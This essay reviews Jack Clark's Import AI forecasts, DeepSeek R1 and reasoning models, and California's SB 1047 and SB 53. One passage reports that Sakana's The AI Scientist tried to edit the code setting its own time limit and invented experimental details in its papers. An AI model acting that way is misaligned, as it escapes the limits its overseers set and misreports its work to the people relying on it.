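Other companies had similar models within three months. DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online on 20 November, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. R1-Lite-Preview beat o1-preview on AIME by 52.5% to 44.6% and by a smaller margin on Codeforces, but trailed on GPQA Diamond, according to DeepSeek's figures in *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The model also showed users its whole chain of thought.

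In issue 393 of Import AI (2024), Clark wrote that DeepSeek was the first company to publicly match OpenAI. This was true only of o1-preview, since OpenAI had already reported 74.4% on AIME for the full o1. A commenter on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024) made this point at the time, and added that rivals' models had a long history of disappointing in practice.

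Alibaba's Qwen team followed in the last week of November with QwQ-32B-Preview. *Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview packs a big punch*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as an experimental open-weight model. The team admitted that the model's reasoning sometimes wandered and that its answers weren't always complete.

DeepSeek released the finished R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper on the method. It started from DeepSeek-V3 and fine-tuned it on a small number of long chains of thought. It then applied reinforcement learning to problems with clear answers, in mathematics and coding for example. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward *r*, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

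advantage = (*r* − average *r* of the group) / standard deviation of *r* in the group

If 4 answers out of 16 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, and each wrong answer has one of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

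R1 roughly matched o1 on AIME and scored a few points below it on GPQA Diamond. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Zvi judged its answers slightly worse than o1's but thought its lower price could make up for that, since users can buy more thinking. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* found the release hard to fit into the usual story of ever-larger scale, because DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers.

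In *Import AI 397*, Clark was most struck by a later step, in which DeepSeek used a partly trained R1 to help produce 800,000 samples, mostly questions with worked answers, and fine-tuned other companies' open-weight models on them. (Clark's headline calls them tokens, but one sample can contain thousands of tokens.) The resulting versions of Qwen and Llama beat o1-mini on a mathematics test and came close to it on Codeforces, although DeepSeek had given them no reinforcement learning. Clark concluded that proliferation was guaranteed. He argued that a government that wanted to control AI would have had to control chains of thought as well as chips, but that "all these forms of control have become moot" now that anyone could download R1 and generate more chains of thought.

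He was right about the spread of reasoning models. Willison listed ones from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Anthropic by the spring of 2025. That November DeepSeek published the weights of a mathematics model that, as Willison noted, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached that standard in July with closed models. But he went too far in saying "moot". The samples let others copy a level of ability that a developer has already reached. Moving beyond it takes more reinforcement learning on a better base model, and serving long chains of thought to millions of users takes many chips.

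### Clark's dated forecasts

Clark set deadlines for several of his forecasts, which is unusual for a commentator and makes them easier to check. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a silver medal, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. In *Import AI 380*, Clark (2024) predicted that by July 2026 an AI system would "beat all humans at the IMO, obtaining the top score", a stronger claim than the gold medal he predicted in his headline.

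AI reached a gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) a year earlier than expected. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI system had yet done so. Days later, OpenAI announced a gold-level result from a reasoning model. According to the statement in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in ordinary language under the contestants' time limits, without tools or the internet. Unlike five of the human contestants that year, it did not get a perfect score.

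In July 2026, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100%, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants did too, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. AI got the top score on time but shared it, and no system can outscore a person with full marks. Clark had made a second wager, that AI would beat all humans in a hard contest in another scientific field. OpenAI's system did so at the 2025 finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. It solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, The Decoder (2025) reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. That settles the wager if programming counts as a scientific field.

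In issue 391 Clark forecast that an AI system working alone would score 80% on FrontierMath by 2028. The mathematician Terence Tao expected that AI would be unable to solve the problems for several years at least, though he thought experts working with AI might solve them in about three years. Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025. In September 2026, less than two years after Clark's forecast, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. The score covers only the hardest problems, not the whole benchmark, but it suggests that Clark's forecast was too cautious, even though it was bolder than Tao's.

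Clark's forecast about science is harder to judge. In August 2024 he covered The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that generates ideas for experiments, runs them and writes them up for $10 to $15 a paper. The papers were of doubtful quality and sometimes included invented experimental details, and when an experiment ran out of time, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit. Clark predicted that AI would generate at least one "genuinely interesting" paper from start to finish by the summer of 2026.

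In March 2025 Sakana announced that a paper by the next version had passed peer review at a conference workshop. The paper reported a negative result, though, and was one of three that Sakana had chosen to submit. A better candidate for fulfilling the forecast is an experiment summarised in daily.dev's *Import AI 454*, in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, for about $18,000, while human researchers closed 23%. The research was interesting, but people had set the problem and the measure of success, so whether the forecast came true depends on how literally one takes "from start to finish".

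The forecast in issue 395, that progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024, can be checked against METR's estimates of the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure for the best model rose from under ten minutes at the end of 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and then to nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It grew four- or fivefold in 2024 and about sevenfold in 2025. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty, so the difference between the years is uncertain.

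Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. This rules out a slowdown and agrees with Clark's forecast for the two years as a whole. But the acceleration began five months before o1, so reasoning models can't be the whole explanation.

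## SB 1047: Anthropic's conditional support and the case for and against the bill

SB 1047 was a California bill meant to stop the most expensive AI models from causing catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. It passed the Senate on 21 May and the Assembly on 28 August, with 48 votes in favour, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Between the bill's introduction and the veto, legislators rewrote much of the text, partly at Anthropic's request.

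### What the bill required

In the spring, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill, a covered model was one that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or one that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well. By the summer Wiener had replaced the performance clause with a cost test. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer kept some responsibility for the modified copy.

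Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for testing the model for dangerous abilities and limiting the risk. The developer had to follow the plan and publish it, minus trade secrets and other sensitive details. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". It had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

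Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm from information an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, on top of any damages.

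### Anthropic's two letters

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators adopted all its amendments. It agreed that developers of frontier models should have safety plans and be honest about them. It mainly objected that the state could sue a company for large penalties because the company's plan fell short, even if nobody had been harmed.

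Anthropic cited its experience with its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The bill would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to help define standards. Anthropic pointed out that the agency would have no experience building frontier models, and argued that if it chose the wrong practices, every developer would be stuck with them.

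Anthropic wanted the law to rely on deterrence. Each company would write and publish its own safety plan. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company failed to adopt or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the plan's quality when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic argued that a laptop manufacturer can't prevent a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so it has a duty to try.

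In August the appropriations committee adopted many of the changes:

| Anthropic's request in July | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another state agency got some of its powers |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm | Mostly, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
| Make the quality of a company's plan a factor in its liability | Yes |
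| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing and AI models | Yes |
| Remove the checks that cloud providers must make on customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No, the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | No |

Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed they dealt with Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

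Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less definite. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said that the new text was halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Amodei thought companies like his could handle the compliance burden, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. He would have preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would act in time. He still worried about the audits, for which a state agency would write binding rules, and the court orders, which he called "a vector for overreach". He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Clark shared the letter on X and told his followers that it was not an endorsement.

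### What Clark wrote in the newsletter

Issues 365 to 382 of *Import AI*, published between March and August, have no item on SB 1047, though the Senate passed the bill and Anthropic sent its first letter in those months. Clark had an awkward choice, since anything he wrote might have looked like Anthropic's position, but his readers did not learn from those issues that his company was trying to change an important AI bill.

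Clark wrote more freely about regulation in general. In *Import AI 377*, published in June, he explained that he often expressed uncertainty about policy in public because he thought many people in the field were overconfident, and he promised to write a blunt statement of his position. Two weeks earlier, in his essay on GPT-2, he had argued that governments do not give power back, so whatever power they receive today is the least they will have in future. The ideas he disliked included new "state-level bureaucracies to create compliance barriers to deployment", and he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's apparent chilling effect on reactor construction as a warning.

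That is close to a description of the Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic asked legislators to abolish seven weeks later. Clark did not name the bill, so he may not have had it in mind, but his personal view on this point matched the company's request. He also wrote that significant regulation might become necessary if AI kept improving as he expected, though he was not sure its supporters had considered how much liberty it would take away.

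In issue 371, Clark recommended an interview with Brian Chau, an opponent of regulation and a founder of Alliance for the Future, a group that expects many AI safety policies to do more harm than good. In an earlier issue, he had blamed the group's existence on safety advocates who lobbied for ideas such as licences. But when witnesses at a congressional hearing criticised President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Clark replied that Congress could barely pass anything of substance, and that the real question was whether doing something was better than doing nothing. Amodei's case for a state law also relied on the weakness of Congress.

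### Supporters, opponents and disappointed allies

Supporters argued that the bill asked for little more than companies had already promised. Sixteen companies had agreed in Seoul in May to publish safety frameworks, but no law required them to follow those frameworks. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the governor, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the bill mostly required developers to have a policy, say what it was and follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted current and former OpenAI employees who had warned that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Supporters also argued that the bill's cost threshold spared universities and nearly all startups, and that a company able to spend $100 million on one training run could afford to test the result.

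One of Clark's items shows why supporters also wanted outside auditors. In issue 368 he covered Aurora-M, a language model whose developers said they had tested it for dangers in line with Biden's executive order. Their test data came from a collection that Clark had helped build at Anthropic. He pointed out that the collection was older than the order and not very detailed, and warned of "potemkin compliance".

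Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, was one of the bill's best-known opponents. In its newsletter, *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, he argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb and which its manufacturer cannot make safe for every purpose. Anthropic's point about laptops partly answers this, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

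That answer fails for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta, argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing such models, on which many startups and researchers depend. Legislators had partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. But the developer still had to take reasonable care that cheaply modified copies would not cause a critical harm, and the only safe course might be to keep a sufficiently capable model closed. Supporters could reply that this was the purpose of the bill, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The dispute therefore depends on how soon open-weight models could give real help with a mass-casualty attack, and in 2024 neither side could show when.

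Some important critics still objected to the bill after the August amendments. In a letter to the speaker of the Assembly published on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility but found "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

Some safety advocates thought Anthropic had done harm by asking for the amendments. Their best argument is that deterrence works badly for catastrophes. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and once a lawsuit would bankrupt a company, the threat of a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful. A state that can act only after the harm also acts too late to protect the victims. A commenter in *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?*, on the forum LessWrong, added that Anthropic had recently joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill, and that a responsible lab would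 push much harder for strong policies. In *AI #78*, even Mowshowitz, who supported the amended bill, counted "big compromises" among the changes.

Anthropic replied that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state was likely to enforce the wrong ones. It also blamed most of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety, and expected a narrower bill to attract more support. The critics were right that Anthropic's proposal was weaker than the original bill, but the version that reached Newsom was a compromise. It kept annual audits and let the attorney general sue before anyone had been harmed.

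### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He objected to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

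These criticisms conflict, as Wiener noted in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. A law that also covered small models would burden far more developers. However, Biden's order already had a way to deal with specialised models, which SB 1047 lacked. The order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold.

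The veto also went against Anthropic's expectations. The amendments had dealt with agencies and penalties, but Newsom's veto message focused on the threshold, which Amodei had defended as a way to spare smaller companies.

### Can a law rest on training compute?

Clark had worked out the price of the threshold in the spring. In a post on his website, Clark assumed that an H100 chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, that a training run uses 40% of this, and that each chip costs $2 an hour:

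10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours ≈ $69 million

He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million. At 2024 prices, the bill's two tests covered nearly the same models, but they would soon have diverged as computing got cheaper. If the price had halved, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $52 million and escaped the law, and a developer could have used about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP before reaching $100 million. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill let the cost threshold change only with inflation. Newsom's complaint that the law would not keep pace with the technology was fair on this point.

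Better training methods also weaken a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released three months after the veto, rivalled the best ordinary chatbots with about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill's original performance clause was meant to cover such models, but it would have been hard to apply before training, when nobody knows how good a model will be. In issue 367, Clark had described another way around a threshold: Sakana AI combined existing open-weight models, without further training, into a 7-billion-parameter model that beat some 70-billion-parameter models on Japanese tests. One argument for the threshold is that dangerous abilities will usually appear first in very expensive models, so a law covering those models gives everyone else some warning.

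Clark was more interested in distributed training. Issue 367 also covered DiPaCo, a Google method that splits a model into many paths and trains them on separate groups of computers. Paths with 150 million parameters matched an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Clark wrote that effective distributed training would break any policy, such as Biden's 10²⁶ threshold, that relied on frontier models coming from a few large data centres.

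Clark followed the subject all year. Issue 381 covered OpenDiLoCo, the startup Prime Intellect's open-source version of a Google DeepMind method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. In issue 384 he reported that another startup, Nous Research, had cut the traffic between chips by a factor of 857 while training a 1.2-billion-parameter model with a method called DisTrO. He warned that this "could be a nothingburger". Issue 395 covered DeMo, which shares only the fastest-changing parts of each update. For a model of about a billion parameters, it cut the traffic from 2,416.6 to 110.32 megabytes per step, a factor of about 22.

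These runs used far less compute than SB 1047's threshold. Nous Research trained its 1.2-billion-parameter DisTrO model on 105 billion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The threshold was about 130,000 times higher. The largest project Clark covered was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained with the help of other companies and volunteers. It finished in November after a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²² FLOP, still 1,700 times below the threshold. In issue 387, Clark compared it with Llama 3.1 405B by number of parameters, a difference of about 40 times. The difference in training compute was more than 600 times, because Meta also used far more text.

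SB 1047 would not have exempted a much larger training run just because it was distributed. The bill counted all the compute that went into a model, wherever the computers were, and its definition of a person included any "group of persons acting in concert". Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and Google was clearly the developer. But California would have found it very hard to sue anonymous volunteers in many countries.

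Distributed training would have done more to weaken the bill's rules for cloud providers. Providers would have had to check customers only on clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit speed. But a developer could have avoided those checks without any new method, because 25,000 H100s in one building would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months at Clark's 40% efficiency.

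Test-time compute is a harder problem for this kind of law. It doesn't count towards a training threshold, so a reasoning model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP could outperform an ordinary one trained with more. Developers can still test a model with a large reasoning budget before release, but only those above the threshold would have had to. Clark did not connect these arguments to SB 1047 when he made them. In issues 367 and 387 he wrote about Biden's order, export controls and AI policy in general, and in issue 395 he discussed test-time compute in terms of progress and cost.

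### SB 53 and the thresholds since

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53, which his office presented in a press release as a way to write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025) called it the AI safety law "that Big Tech supported", although some large companies had lobbied against it.

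SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on new models, and to protect whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report most serious incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024. The law does not require annual audits or create special liability for catastrophes, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter called it a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

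Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, praising the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. This description of SB 1047 was harsher than Amodei's in August 2024, when he told Newsom that the amended bill let companies decide the details of their own plans. He also warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 makes companies keep their promises but largely leaves out the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

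Anthropic said it would still prefer a federal law, and Clark publicly said the same. A critic later alleged, citing unnamed sources, that Clark had privately urged Republican congressman Jay Obernolte in December 2024 to have federal law override state AI laws. Another commenter objected that nobody could judge the claim without knowing what Obernolte was already planning and what Clark had said to him. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

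SB 53, which Newsom signed, keeps the compute threshold he had criticised in SB 1047 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a test that replaces SB 1047's training-cost test. The compute threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers the training of reasoning models but not their test-time compute. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

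The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Clark predicted in 2024 that the threshold would cover far more companies and models than European legislators expected, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. California's threshold may change, because SB 53 gives the state's Department of Technology until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether legislators should update the definition of a frontier model.
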